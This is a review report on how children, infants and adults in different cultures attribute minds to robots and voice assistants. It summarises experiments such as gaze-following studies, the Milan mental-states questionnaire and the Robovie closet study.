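# How Children and Cultures Differ in Attributing Minds to Machines

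## What it means to attribute a mind to a machine, and where the tendency may come from

Mind attribution is the act of judging or treating something as having mental states, whether or not it has them. People do this with one another and with their pets, and many extend it to robots, vacuum cleaners and smart speakers. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, asked American children aged four to eleven about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, including whether it has "feelings, like happy and sad". Younger children tended to attribute more of a mental life to Alexa than older children did. Adults also differ, and one often-repeated claim is that Shinto disposes Japanese people to attribute more of a mind to robots than Europeans or Americans do.

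Psychologists care about these differences partly because they may show where the capacity to attribute minds comes from. People may learn it, and be able to learn to use it differently, or they may inherit a mechanism that responds automatically to certain cues. The answer affects how far anyone should trust the capacity when judging things very unlike the people and animals among which it developed. The studies in this report examine the people making these judgments and do not test whether Alexa feels anything.

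### Mind attribution and its neighbours

The most common term in this field is anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human characteristics to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) counts motivations, intentions and emotions among those characteristics, so much anthropomorphism is also mind attribution. But either can occur without the other. An observer can notice that a robot has arms and a face without supposing that it thinks, and someone who says that a frog is hungry attributes a mental state without ascribing anything uniquely human.

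Spatola and colleagues (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, criticize researchers for using "anthropomorphism" to refer to several processes. They separate explaining a thing's behaviour by its mental states, classing the thing as more or less human, and endowing it with a spirit. In their test of the first process, participants look at pictures of iCub, a humanoid robot, doing everyday activities, and rate how well two sentences describe each scene. One sentence might describe the robot as "scanning the environment" and the other as "interested in these objects". A participant can prefer the second description without thinking that iCub is nearly human or has a spirit.

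Animism has two senses that are easily confused. Childhood animism, described by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, is young children's tendency to ascribe life or awareness to inanimate things before they learn better. Cultural animism is a tradition or outlook, held by adults and passed on, in which objects and natural things can have a spirit or soul. Spatola and colleagues add that an animist need not model this spirit on a human one, because people and things are thought to share an essence that is not specifically human. Anthropomorphism, by contrast, is modeled on humans, which puts it closer to anthropocentrism, the view that humans are set apart from and above everything else.

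Moral care, the judgment that mistreating something is wrong, often accompanies mind attribution. *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) lists it among the things at stake when people perceive an agent as humanlike. But a child may object to kicking a robot without thinking it has a mind, because the robot is expensive or because kicking is bad manners. Flanagan and colleagues also asked the children in their study about Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and Nao, a small humanoid robot. The children credited Roomba with less thinking than Nao or Alexa, yet they objected to hitting or yelling at all three to about the same degree. Liking is even less closely tied to mind attribution, since many people are fond of an old car without believing it has an inner life.

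### Agency and experience; body, heart and mind

People do not seem to treat "mind" as a single quantity that a thing has more or less of. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) did the most to establish this. The study used an online survey about thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a family dog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God, and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each of the 2,399 completed surveys, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one of eighteen mental capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain.

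The researchers averaged the ratings and grouped together capacities that ranked the characters in much the same order. This produced two groups, experience and agency. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8 per cent.

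The smaller factor still matters because the two factors correlate with different moral judgments. Gray and colleagues also asked which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death, and which it would be more painful to harm. Deserving punishment correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) and weakly with experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Liking a character correlated with both. This pattern suggests that someone who thinks a robot can plan but cannot suffer has some reason to blame it but little reason to avoid harming it. The findings are limited because Kismet was the only machine on the list, so the dimensions come largely from comparisons among humans, animals and God. The typical respondent was also a white Christian American of about thirty with some college education.

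Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, accepted the earlier survey's finding but disputed how others had interpreted it. No participant in that survey had compared one capacity with another. One group could rank the characters for joy much as another group ranked them for pain without anyone thinking that joy and pain belong together. In their first study, Weisman and colleagues therefore asked each participant to rate either a beetle or a robot on forty capacities, using a scale from 0 to 6, to see which capacities people tended to attribute together.

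Three clusters came out, and they came out again in three further studies, the last of which used twenty-one entities from a stapler to an adult human:

- **Body:** hunger, pain, tiredness, fear, and also free will.
- **Heart:** embarrassment, pride, guilt, telling right from wrong, self-restraint.
- **Mind:** seeing, remembering, sensing temperature, recognising someone, making choices, working toward a goal.

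Each cluster mixes experience with agency. Free will falls in the same cluster as hunger, and Weisman and colleagues suspect this is because participants took it to mean the ability to start moving without being pushed, which roughly separates animals from inanimate objects. When the team repeated the earlier survey using its original method, they again found agency and experience. They suggest that agency and experience distinguish one being from another, while body, heart and mind group the capacities within any one being. They had tested only American adults, and said they did not know whether people elsewhere would divide things up the same way.

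The adults in these studies readily agreed that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, but they largely denied that it has free will or can tell right from wrong. Their answer to whether the robot has a mind will depend on which of these abilities they think of first, so two people could give opposite answers while agreeing on which abilities it has.

Children may group mental abilities differently from adults. In a later reanalysis of their data, Weisman, Dweck and Markman describe the three units as in place by the ages of seven to nine in the United States, which leaves open how a four-year-old groups these abilities. Flanagan and colleagues found that children's answers fell into clusters, which they named experience, mind and moral treatment. The "mind" cluster included knowing good from bad, which the adults had grouped with pride and guilt. The clusters also varied by machine.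 Having feelings was grouped with pain and hunger for Roomba, but more with thinking for Alexa. A child who says that Alexa has feelings may therefore mean something different from a child who says the same of a vacuum cleaner.

### Fast responses and considered answers

All the results so far come from people who read or heard a sentence about a robot, thought about it briefly, and chose a number. But people also respond to machines without thinking first. Someone might step aside for a robot vacuum cleaner and apologize to it, yet be puzzled to hear that this amounted to a belief about its feelings. Infants cannot fill in a questionnaire, so researchers measure where they look, for how long, and whose gaze they follow.

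We can call the first kind of evidence a considered answer and the second a fast response. The two can differ within one person, much as two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Education might change only people's considered answers about robots, or, with enough exposure, it might change both.

Each measure has its own weakness. A long look from an infant shows that the infant found something notable, but concluding that the infant took the shape for an agent requires a further argument. Considered answers depend on wording. Flanagan and colleagues point out that "on purpose" means intentionally when said of a person but may mean "by design" when said of a machine. A child who says that a vacuum cleaner crossed the carpet on purpose might be crediting it with an intention, or might understand that somebody programmed it.

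### Three accounts of the tendency

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed around 1980 that people over-detect living agents because doing so benefited their ancestors. Suppose a rustle in the grass comes from a predator with probability *p*. If ignoring a real predator does harm *M* and fleeing from the wind does harm *F*, fleeing is the better policy whenever *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is ninety-nine times as harmful as a false alarm, an animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above one per cent. Selection would then favour a mechanism that needs little evidence to register an agent, and most of its detections from weak evidence would be false.

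The psychologist Justin Barrett named this mechanism the hyperactive (or hypersensitive) agency detection device and used it to help explain belief in gods and spirits. His review *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (2000) belongs to a wider programme that traces seemingly extraordinary religious thoughts to ordinary cognition. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, write that the device has met several strong critiques and gained no supportive empirical evidence, and they propose a theory based on motivation instead. Their critique concerns religious belief, so the mechanism might still help explain how people respond to robots. However, while cues such as self-started movement might make a person register an agent, thinking that the agent is sad requires a further step.

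On one account, children learn what has a mind, and what minds are like, from what they see and what others tell them. Meltzoff and Gopnik (2013), in *Learning about the mind from evidence*, contrast a view of this kind with theories on which the essentials of adult understanding are present from the start and development changes relatively little. The learning account allows that infants may start with some understanding of minds, as long as evidence can revise it. People would then learn about machines in the same way, and a child who grows up with talking speakers has different evidence from a grandparent who first encountered them at seventy. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that familiarity with how a device works, and with what it cannot do, may make children less impressed by its voice or movements. They also mention other explanations for why children attribute minds to machines less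 as they get older, including general cognitive growth and a developing bias in favour of humans, neither of which requires experience with machines.

The three-factor theory of Epley and colleagues tries to explain why the same person anthropomorphises at one moment and not at another. The first factor is knowledge. People know most about being human, because they live it, so they first understand an unfamiliar thing in human terms and correct that guess as they learn about other kinds of thing. The second factor, effectance motivation, is the wish to explain and predict. Waytz's *Making meaning by seeing human* traces the term to a 1959 proposal about the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings. People are more likely to talk about a computer's moods if it crashes at random than if it is reliable. The third factor is sociality motivation, the desire for company, which should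 make lonely people more likely to attribute a mind to a machine.

Taken in their plain forms, the accounts lead to these expectations:

| Account | Infants | Age | Experience of machines | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved tracker | Respond early to cues such as self-started movement, without teaching | Fast responses persist; considered answers may change | Changes what people say more than how they first respond | The same cues work everywhere; interpretations vary |
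| Learned capacity | Responses depend on what the infant has already seen | Judgments shift as evidence builds up, in either direction | Can produce lasting change in both kinds of response | Judgments differ where children see and hear different things |
| Three-factor theory | Extend what they know of people to other things | Attribution falls as knowledge of non-human things grows | Falls with understanding; rises when a machine is unpredictable or company is scarce | Varies with the alternatives to the human model that a culture supplies |

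The rows overlap a good deal. Older children's more sceptical answers about Alexa fit all of them, because a child can learn what to say even if the tracker never changes. Fast responses distinguish between the rows better, particularly in infants who have had little time to learn and no lessons about robots. Even then, a few months of watching people move is a lot of evidence, so an early response may still be learned. An inherited mechanism can also mature late, as adult teeth do.

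## Experiments with infants and with moving shapes

### What a look can show

The simplest way to measure an infant's response is to show two displays and time how long the infant looks at each. If newborns look longer at an object that changes speed than at one that moves steadily, they can tell the two apart and the first holds their attention better. But infants also look longer at things that are merely bright or unfamiliar.

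In another method, experimenters build up an expectation and then break it. For example, an infant watches a box slide repeatedly toward a ball on the left, never toward a cup on the right, until the infant starts to lose interest. The experimenter then swaps the ball and the cup, and the box takes either its old path, which now leads to the cup, or a new path to the ball. An infant who looks longer when the box takes the old path has apparently understood the earlier movement as movement toward the ball, and finds a new destination more notable than a new direction. Psychologists call this attributing a goal to the box. This is a weak sense of "goal", because the infant may connect the box with the ball without supposing that the box wants anything.

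In a gaze-following experiment, a person or object faces the infant, turns to one side and stays there, and a coder records where the infant looks next. Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010) point out in *“Social” robots are psychological agents for infants* that adults follow the gaze of a person who turns toward something, but do not do this when a swivel chair spins. Infants of 12 to 18 months also stop following a person who turns with closed eyes or a blindfold. So an infant who follows a robot's "gaze" may be treating the robot as something that can see.

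Gaze following may have a simpler explanation, however. A baby who happens to look where a parent looks will often find something interesting there, and may pick up the habit for that reason alone. In *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021) describe how an earlier team taught a robot to follow gaze through this kind of social reinforcement. The robot learned in stages, and they report evidence that infants do too. If simple reinforcement can produce gaze following, the behaviour by itself cannot show that an infant understands seeing.

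### Newborns

Responses in the first days of life are the best available evidence of what is present before much learning. In *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2021) compared newborns' responses to an object moving at constant speed and one that abruptly changed speed, as an animal can but a rolling ball usually cannot. Newborns preferred the changing object when it changed speed more than once, but showed no preference when it only sped up or only slowed down.

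Two things attract newborns, movement and anything arranged like a face, according to the review *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*. Newborns look longer at a simple geometric pattern with more elements in its upper half than at the same pattern upside down. This bias would usually lead them to faces even if they had no idea what a face is. Newly hatched chicks, which have had hardly any time to learn, also attend more to animate agents than to inanimate motion, according to *Early Attention to Animacy*.

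*I like the way you move* describes a disagreement among researchers about what the newborn preference consists of. Some think infants are born with mechanisms specifically for detecting animate things. Others think infants are born with more general biases in attention that happen to pick out animals and people, and that they learn about animacy from what those biases lead them to watch. A preference for speed changes fits either view. It doesn't show that newborns attribute minds, since a newborn could be drawn to a moving thing without registering it as an agent.

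### Goals and conversation

Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, found that five-month-olds treated a self-propelled box as having a goal. This fits the view that infants have a specialised system that responds to features such as self-propulsion. The study also tested the view that infants learn about goals from dealing with people and gradually extend the idea, which predicts that young infants attribute goals only to people.

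Kamewari and colleagues (2005) found that infants of six and a half months attributed goals to a human's action and to the motion of a humanoid robot, which suggested that infants this age attribute goals only to humans and human-like things. But *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* reported that infants of the same age attribute goals to inanimate agents too. So a humanlike body does not seem to be necessary, although it may help when the movement gives few clues about the goal. The results count against the simplest learning view, in which infants attribute goals first to people and only later to machines, but they do not rule out other kinds of learning before five months.

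Treating a robot as someone to talk to attributes more to it than treating it as heading somewhere. One looking-time experiment tested whether ten-month-olds expect people to speak to a humanoid robot. Infants first saw the robot with an actor, either interacting as a person would, making humanlike movements without interacting, or standing still. A second actor then talked either to the robot or to the first actor. Infants who had seen the robot stand still or move without interacting looked longer when the second actor talked to the robot, as though they found this odder. Infants who had seen the robot interact looked about equally long in both cases.

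The experimenters concluded that infants interpret an interactive robot as a communicative agent. They based this on infants looking equally long at two events, which could have other explanations. For instance, infants might have found the interactive robot interesting and kept watching it whatever anyone did. The comparison between groups is more informative. Infants responded to a robot that only moved like a human much as they did to a motionless one, so something about the exchange with the actor must have mattered.

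### Whose gaze infants follow

The gaze-following experiments separate the cues more finely. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, tested 83 twelve-month-olds and analysed 80. Most faced an object about the size of a dog, covered in brown fur, that could beep, flash a light and turn. For some infants the object had eyes, a nose and ears, and for some it responded to them, beeping when they made a sound and flashing when they moved. To separate the effect of responsiveness from that of activity alone, the experimenters gave each infant in an unresponsive condition the same amount of beeping and flashing as a matched infant in a responsive condition. A fifth group faced a woman or man who answered with words and winks.

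After a minute the person or object turned 45 degrees. The experimenters counted the infant's looks in that direction and subtracted looks in the other direction, so the score expected by chance was zero.

| What the infant faced | Infants analysed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| A responsive person | 15 | 1.62 |
| A responsive object with a face | 13 | 1.54 |
| A responsive object without a face | 20 | 1.35 |
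| An unresponsive object with a face | 13 | 1.18 |
| An unresponsive object without a face | 19 | −0.46 |

All the scores except the last were reliably above chance. Either a face or a timely response was enough, and having both added little. The person scored no higher than the furry object with both. The object in the last row started moving by itself and had a distinguishable front end, yet infants did not follow it. Self-started movement was therefore not enough here, although it is the cue the evolved tracker account relies on most. Luo and Baillargeon found that a self-propelled box could elicit goal attribution at five months, so a cue can be enough for one response and not for another.

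Johnson and colleagues argue that the pattern is hard to explain as a reflex to a turning shape, because the shape and the turn were the same in the condition where infants did not follow. It is also hard to explain as a habit formed with parents, unless there is a reason the habit would extend to a faceless, furry object that beeps in response. They concede that infants might have learned to follow whatever responds to them. They think the results support an early concept of an intentional being, but say the debate is not resolved. In related work by Johnson, adults who watched an experimenter interact with the same object explained its turning in mental terms, such as "looking around the room", in exactly the three conditions in which infants had followed it.

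Meltzoff and colleagues tested whether infants could pick up the relevant evidence just by watching. They divided 64 eighteen-month-olds into four groups of sixteen and used a metallic humanoid robot half a metre tall. In the social-interaction group, the infant watched the robot and an adult take turns for under two minutes. The adult asked "Where is your tummy?" and the robot touched its torso; the adult raised an arm and the robot copied her; later the adult copied the robot. A second group saw the robot make the same movements beside an adult who did nothing. In the third group, both moved, but the adult performed her actions in reverse order so that they didn't match the robot's. In the last group, the adult talked and gestured to a robot that never moved.

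The adult then left, and the robot turned its head four times, each time toward one of two objects. The test was stricter than the 1998 study's, which counted any look to the correct side. Infants had to turn and look at the object itself for at least a third of a second.

Thirteen of the sixteen infants in the social-interaction group followed the robot's gaze at least once. In the other groups, seven did so when the adult had been passive, nine when the actions had not matched, and three when the robot had been still. Only the social-interaction group scored reliably above chance across the four turns. Meltzoff and colleagues conclude that infants use a robot's exchanges with other people as evidence that it can see, and suggest that imitation is an especially strong cue.

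The evidence for the last part of this is weaker than for the first. The difference between thirteen and three is very unlikely to be due to chance (a Fisher's exact test on the published counts gives a probability of about 0.001). The probability is about 0.25 for thirteen against nine and about 0.07 for thirteen against seven, so the case that interaction adds something to movement relies on the overall trend. Another difference between the groups was that the still robot did not raise and lower its arms to attract attention before the first and third turns, while the robot in the other groups did. Even in the best group the effect was small, with an average score of 0.56 on a scale from −4 to 4.

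The two studies found different effects of faces. The metallic robot had a head with two dark circles for eyes, but these had little effect without movement or interaction, whereas the furry object's face was enough even when its activity had nothing to do with the infant. Meltzoff and colleagues suggest that their infants may have taken the robot's silence while an adult spoke to it as evidence that it could not see. This can't fully explain the difference, because infants followed the unresponsive furry object even though it also ignored an adult's greeting. But that object beeped and flashed for a minute afterwards, and the infants in that study were six months younger and faced an easier test. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences matters.

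Other results suggest that 17-month-olds anticipate a robot's actions much as they do a person's, but are less influenced by its gaze. Manzi et al. (2022), in *Infants’ Prediction of Humanoid Robot’s Goal-Directed Action*, found that infants of this age looked ahead to the goal of a robot's action as readily as to the goal of a human's. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, 32 infants watched a human or a robot look toward or away from an object while acting on it. The human's gaze influenced the infants' attention to the object more than the robot's did.

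### How much weight the infant results can bear

Most of these experiments put between a dozen and twenty infants in each group. Infants are also hard to test. Meltzoff and colleagues analysed 64 infants and excluded another 30, mostly because the robot malfunctioned or the child fussed. Striking results from small groups can fail to replicate, as has happened with one of the best-known findings in the field.

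In the original 2007 experiment, infants of six and ten months watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. One character bumped it up and another bumped it down. Infants then reached for the helper more often than for the hinderer, which seemed to show that they evaluate others by how they treat third parties. Critics answered that the infants just liked whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) compared the effect of bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the climber looked toward its goal, and defended the social explanation.

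Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the experiment in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of the 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance. ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that pool data to get large samples of infants, then ran a coordinated replication. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports evidence against a preference for helpers in this hill experiment and concludes that the effect is weaker than previously estimated, is absent, or develops later.

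The replication does not overturn the work on robots and boxes, because an infant could register that the climber is heading for the top and still not care who helps it. It does make it unwise to rely on any single infant result, particularly one taken as evidence of a rich judgment. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade, finds that some infant results replicate well and others do not, and that current methods have limits that testing more infants alone cannot fix. For example, a larger study can show with more certainty that infants look longer at something, but not what they think they are looking at.

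### Moving shapes in Berlin and Amazonia

Adults, too, see goals in movement. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of triangles and circles, and viewers had the strong impression that, for example, one triangle was trying to catch another. If such impressions depended on experience with cartoons or video games, people with little experience of either should have trouble forming them.

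In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (2005), Barrett, Todd and colleagues tested this with German adults in Berlin and Shuar adults from a village in Amazonian Ecuador. The first author is the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett, not Justin Barrett, who named the agency detection device. The Shuar participants lived mainly by hunting and gardening. They had seen televisions and computers in town but had almost never used a computer, and many were surprised to see dots moving on the screen.

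To make the animations, the team had pairs of Germans in separate rooms steer two arrowheads around a screen. Each pair received an instruction such as "chasing", and earned money whenever a third person, watching only the arrowheads, guessed it correctly. The team kept the clearest recordings and replaced the arrowheads with dots. Participants in both countries then watched twenty-second clips of chasing, fighting, following or playing, and chose between two of these labels for each clip. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The 40 Germans got 80 per cent right and the 23 Shuar got 79 per cent. The two groups also made similar mistakes, most often choosing "playing" when it was wrong.

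Participants never had to decide whether the dots' movements were intentional, because both labels described intentional actions. They could also do fairly well by attending to speed, since the chasing arrowheads in the original recordings averaged about 740 pixels a second and the following ones about 140. People had steered the dots with these intentions, so participants were right to see intentions in the movement. The experiment shows that people in two very different societies can read intentions from movement, but not that they would attribute intentions to a machine that has none.

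*Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures*, a study of the Kreung in the highlands of Cambodia, avoids the first of these problems because some participants described what they saw in their own words. It used point-light displays, which reduce a moving body to a few dots at places such as the joints. Kreung viewers recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride in Western displays more often than chance, but not love. This suggests that much of the skill is shared across cultures and some of it is learned locally.

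Barrett and colleagues call their conclusion about universality tentative because they compared only two societies. The results from the German children complicate it further, since four- and five-year-olds chose the correct label about 64 per cent of the time, but three-year-olds did no better than chance. The researchers suspect that the youngest children had trouble with the labels or the artificial display, and they cite evidence that even infants attribute goals to moving shapes. That explanation is plausible, and it also shows how far children's spoken answers can lag behind what their looking suggests they understand.

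Infants' reactions to a robot may not match what they say about robots when they are older. An infant who turned to see what a robot was looking at might say at age seven that robots cannot see, but none of these experiments followed the same children for long enough to find out. Machines also differ in which cues they offer. A face, self-started movement and a timely response can each draw some reaction within the first eighteen months, at least in some settings. A smart speaker has no face and does not move, so of these cues it offers only the response, and it responds in words, which the infants in these studies were mostly too young to understand.

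## What children of different ages say about robots

### From childhood animism to separate properties

Piaget asked children whether the sun, the wind, bicycles and many other things were alive or aware of anything, and in *The Child's Conception of the World* (1929) he described four stages in their beliefs about awareness. At first a child may think almost any object is aware, then only things that move, then only things that move by themselves, and finally only animals. Children at the third stage no longer consider a bicycle aware, because it needs a rider, but they still consider the wind aware. *A Robot Is Not Worth Another* (Manzi, Peretti and colleagues, 2020) summarises Piaget as holding that the tendency to see objects as aware is common before age six and fades around nine. On this scheme, children should consider a robot that walks unaided to be aware until they reach the last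 stage.

The American psychologist Susan Carey objected in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985) that such answers come from a lack of biological knowledge, not from a belief that life is everywhere. Adults understand eating, growing, reproducing and dying as connected parts of being alive. A young child does not yet know how these are connected, and so has to guess what the question means. A child who calls the sun alive may only mean that it moves, or that it is shining today. If Carey is right, researchers will learn more by asking about particular properties than by asking whether something is alive.

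In 2007, Jennifer Jipson and Susan Gelman studied what children believe about a robotic dog. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, report that the four- and five-year-olds in that study rarely attributed biological properties to the dog but did attribute psychological and perceptual ones. So a four-year-old can think that something sees or feels without thinking it is alive.

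Older children sometimes attribute more to machines than younger children do. In a 1995 study by Scaife and van Duuren, which Kahn and colleagues describe, five-year-olds said that people have brains but that robots, computers and dolls do not. Seven- and eleven-year-olds said that a robot does have a brain, but not quite like a human's. The older children may simply have learned that a machine that behaves cleverly needs something inside to control it.

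### Twenty-five questions about a robot

Psychologists at the Catholic University in Milan have asked about mental properties more systematically, using the Attribution of Mental States questionnaire. A child looks at a picture of a person and a picture of a robot and answers the same 25 yes-or-no questions about each. There are five questions each on perception, emotion, desires and intentions, imagination (including pretending and making jokes), and knowledge and thought. The answers about the person serve as a baseline, since a low score for the robot means little if the child gives the person a low score too.

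Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, asked these questions of 94 children in Milan: 22 aged three, 24 aged five, 25 aged seven and 23 aged nine. The robot was Nao. Children who said yes also chose between "a little bit" and "very much", so each group of five questions gave a score from 0 to 10. The table shows where children scored the person reliably higher than the robot.

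| Kind of mental state | Age 3 | Age 5 | Age 7 | Age 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Person higher | Person higher | Person higher | Person higher |
| Knowledge | Person higher | Borderline | Person higher | Person higher |
| Emotion | No reliable gap | No reliable gap | Person higher | Person higher |
| Imagination | No reliable gap | No reliable gap | Person higher | Person higher |
| Desires and intentions | No reliable gap | No reliable gap | No reliable gap | Person higher |

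Even three-year-olds distinguished a robot from a person in some respects, and older children did so for more kinds of mental state. By age nine, the gap between robot and person for desires and intentions was four points out of ten. With fewer than thirty children in each group, though, the study may have missed small differences, so an empty cell does not show that children saw none.

The same children played a guessing game, once with a person and once with Nao. A researcher hid a doll under one of two boxes, and the partner guessed where it was before the child did. The researchers arranged for the partner to guess right at first, then wrong, then right again, and counted how many rounds the child took to start or stop following the partner's guesses. Overall, children followed Nao about as readily as they followed the person, although they had credited it with less of a mind. But neither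 partner could see where the doll was, so following one meant betting on its luck more than trusting its knowledge. Children who understood that people can have false beliefs tended to follow both partners less.

Manzi and colleagues asked whether the robot's body matters by comparing Nao, which has legs, fingers and a fairly detailed face, with Robovie, a more mechanical-looking humanoid with wheels and no hands. They analysed answers from 144 Italian children aged five, seven and nine, each of whom judged a picture of a person and a picture of one of the robots. On average, children said yes to 4.6 out of every five questions about the person and 2.7 out of every five about the robot. Five-year-olds said yes to more of the robot questions than older children did, averaging 0.44 more in every five than seven-year-olds and 0.62 more than nine-year-olds.

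Children also attributed more mental abilities to Nao than to Robovie. Five-year-olds distinguished between the two robots only on perception and knowledge, while older children did so on everything except imagination. So as children get older, they become more reluctant to attribute a mind to robots and pay more attention to what kind of robot they are looking at.

Contrary to the general trend, five-year-olds attributed less emotion to Nao than older children did, because they tended to deny that it could feel anger, sadness or fear. Manzi and colleagues think the youngest children saw Nao as a "good" playmate who could only be happy.

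This also complicates the table above. The Nao groups in the two Milan studies have the same numbers of children and of girls at each of the three shared ages, so they may well be the same children. If so, the studies are not independent confirmations. And if five-year-olds gave Nao low scores for emotion, their scores for the robot and the person probably did not differ because they scored the person low too.

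Neither study shows that the five headings match divisions in children's own thinking. In *Development and validation of the Attribution of Mental States Questionnaire (AMS-Q)*, Miraglia, Peretti and colleagues (2023) analysed 378 Italian adults' answers about human silhouettes on a revised version of the questionnaire. The items fell into three groups: negative states, positive or neutral states, and the senses. Separating pleasant from unpleasant states would suit the five-year-olds' answers about Nao better than a single heading for emotion.

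### Predicting what a robot will do

It is harder to work out what a robot will do when it has the facts wrong than to agree that a robot can think. In *Theory of Robot Mind*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this with the robot Nao, which they introduced to Chinese children as "Naonao". The robot held a ball, said it would put the ball in a box and come back for it, and left the room. The experimenter then had the child move the ball to a bag and asked where Naonao would look first. In a second task, the child saw the experimenter replace the sweets in a sweet box with crayons and had to say what Naonao, which had never seen the box, would answer if asked what was inside.

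Of 20 typically developing children aged five to seven, 55 per cent got both questions right and 10 per cent got both wrong. Of 20 autistic children of similar age and IQ, 20 per cent got both right and 45 per cent got both wrong. All the children remembered where the ball and the sweets had been and knew where each was now, so forgetting cannot explain the difference.

Earlier research had found that autistic children have similar difficulty predicting what a person with a false belief will do. That would make sense if children use the same ability for robots as for people. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test the same children with a human partner, so they could not compare the two. A child can also predict correctly without thinking that the robot believes anything. To predict that a satnav with an old map will choose a closed road, a driver only needs to know what the map shows.

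### A robot that objects

The children in Milan judged pictures, whereas Kahn and colleagues had children interact with a robot that said it had feelings. They recruited 90 children through the University of Washington, 30 each aged nine, twelve and fifteen, and each child spent about fifteen minutes with the robot, Robovie. A hidden operator controlled Robovie, although 81 per cent of the children later rejected the suggestion that someone had been controlling it.

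The robot Robovie greeted each child, talked about coral, asked for help moving a ball, and complimented the child's shoes but got their colour wrong. More than half of the children did not correct it, and over a third of these said afterwards that they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward. Robovie then played a guessing game with each child and asked for a hug, which 94 per cent of the children gave.

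During the next game, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie replied that this was unfair and hurt its feelings. At the closet door it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet." The experimenter put it in anyway, and another researcher interviewed the child for fifty minutes.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
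| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% |

The nine- and twelve-year-olds answered most questions similarly, but fifteen-year-olds were less likely to see Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being. Kahn and colleagues still classed more than half of the fifteen-year-olds as seeing it this way, so they warn against concluding that children simply grow out of a mistake. Whether a majority of fifteen-year-olds attributed a mind to Robovie depends on which mental states one counts. Seventy per cent thought it was intelligent, but fewer than half thought it had feelings.

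In their moral judgements, the children placed Robovie between a person and a tool. Across all ages, 54 per cent said that it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98 per cent for a person and none for a broom. Kahn and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, under which a child also had to say that the act would be wrong in a country where everyone did it, and give a reason based on fairness or the victim's welfare. Thirty-one per cent of the children met this standard when asked about Robovie, and 74 per cent when asked about a person.

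A child might also object to harming a robot because it belongs to someone. To rule this out, the interviewer described an Earth with no people left, where visiting aliens crush robots like Robovie for recycling. Seventy-nine per cent of the children said this would be wrong. Eight of the 90 children showed strong moral concern for Robovie but thought it had relatively little mental or social life.

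These percentages are not comparable with the scores from Milan, because the researchers designed the whole session to build a relationship between the child and Robovie. The robot also told the children that it was scared and that its feelings were hurt, and some of them may have believed it. Children of all three ages saw the same performance, so the fall at fifteen is more informative than the percentages themselves.

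### Pushing a robot over

Kahn and colleagues suggested that adolescents might be more sceptical about robots than any other age group, but their study included no adults. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 415 children and one with 156 adults in the United States. In the first, 116 children aged four to thirteen heard one story in which a boy called Matt pushed Drew to the ground and another in which Matt called Drew a mean name. Drew was a boy for some children and a robot or a toy bear for others. The children said whether this had hurt Drew and what Drew could do or feel, on a scale from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot). The adults heard the same stories.

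| Average rating from 0 to 3 | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Agency, adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience, children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Experience, adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Hurt, children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Hurt, adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Children and adults disagreed far more about what the robot can feel than about what it can plan or remember, with a gap of 1.4 points for experience and 0.4 for agency. But their ratings of the toy bear's experience also differed by almost a full point, so only about a third of the disagreement about the robot's feelings can reflect anything particular to robots.

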